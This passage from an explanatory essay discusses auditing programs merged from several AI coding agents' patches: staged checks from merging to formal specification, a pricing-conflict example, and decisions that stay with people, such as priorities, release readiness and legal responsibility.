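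But somebody has to think of that property and state it precisely. A proof about Agent A's version also wouldn't cover the merged program, because B's patch adds a new way to change prices, so the proof has to be checked again after every merge that affects it. The agents in the Fermat runs had an easier task because the theorem and its main steps were already exact statements.

Subramanian and colleagues propose ordering the checks from weakest to strongest: whether the text merges, whether the program builds, whether it passes its tests, and whether it meets a formal specification. A pass at one stage should never count as a pass at the next. They tested only the first stage, so an auditor can't tell from their work what resources the later stages would require or how many faults they would catch.

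### Decisions that people still have to make

Tests and proofs can show whether a program does what somebody specified, but not whether two principals should both get what they asked for. In the earlier example of a 10% discount and a handling fee of 2, the merged program charged 97 for goods priced at 100: 90 after the discount, 5 for shipping and 2 for the fee. That is correct if the shop wants both changes. But the principal who asked for the discount might have wanted to advertise a price with no extra fees. An auditor has to ask the principals, or somebody with authority over both.

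Whether something counts as a bug may be a matter of choice. To make its website faster, the shop might accept minute-old prices on a page that customers browse, but not on the page where they pay. Once someone has decided this, agents can write the code and tests.

People also have to decide which change to give up when two can't be combined. BulkPR-Bench counts every pull request equally, and Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out business value, urgency and the severity of possible harm. Merging a patch that fixes a security flaw gives the same score as merging one that changes the colour of a button.

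Finally, somebody has to decide when the program is safe enough to release, since the audit may have missed some faults. The person who used the agent may be legally responsible for those faults. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study by Treude, which found that coding agents' terms of service consistently made the user legally responsible for the generated code. If 20 users each started one agent, the terms don't settle who is responsible for a fault that exists only when the agents' patches are combined.
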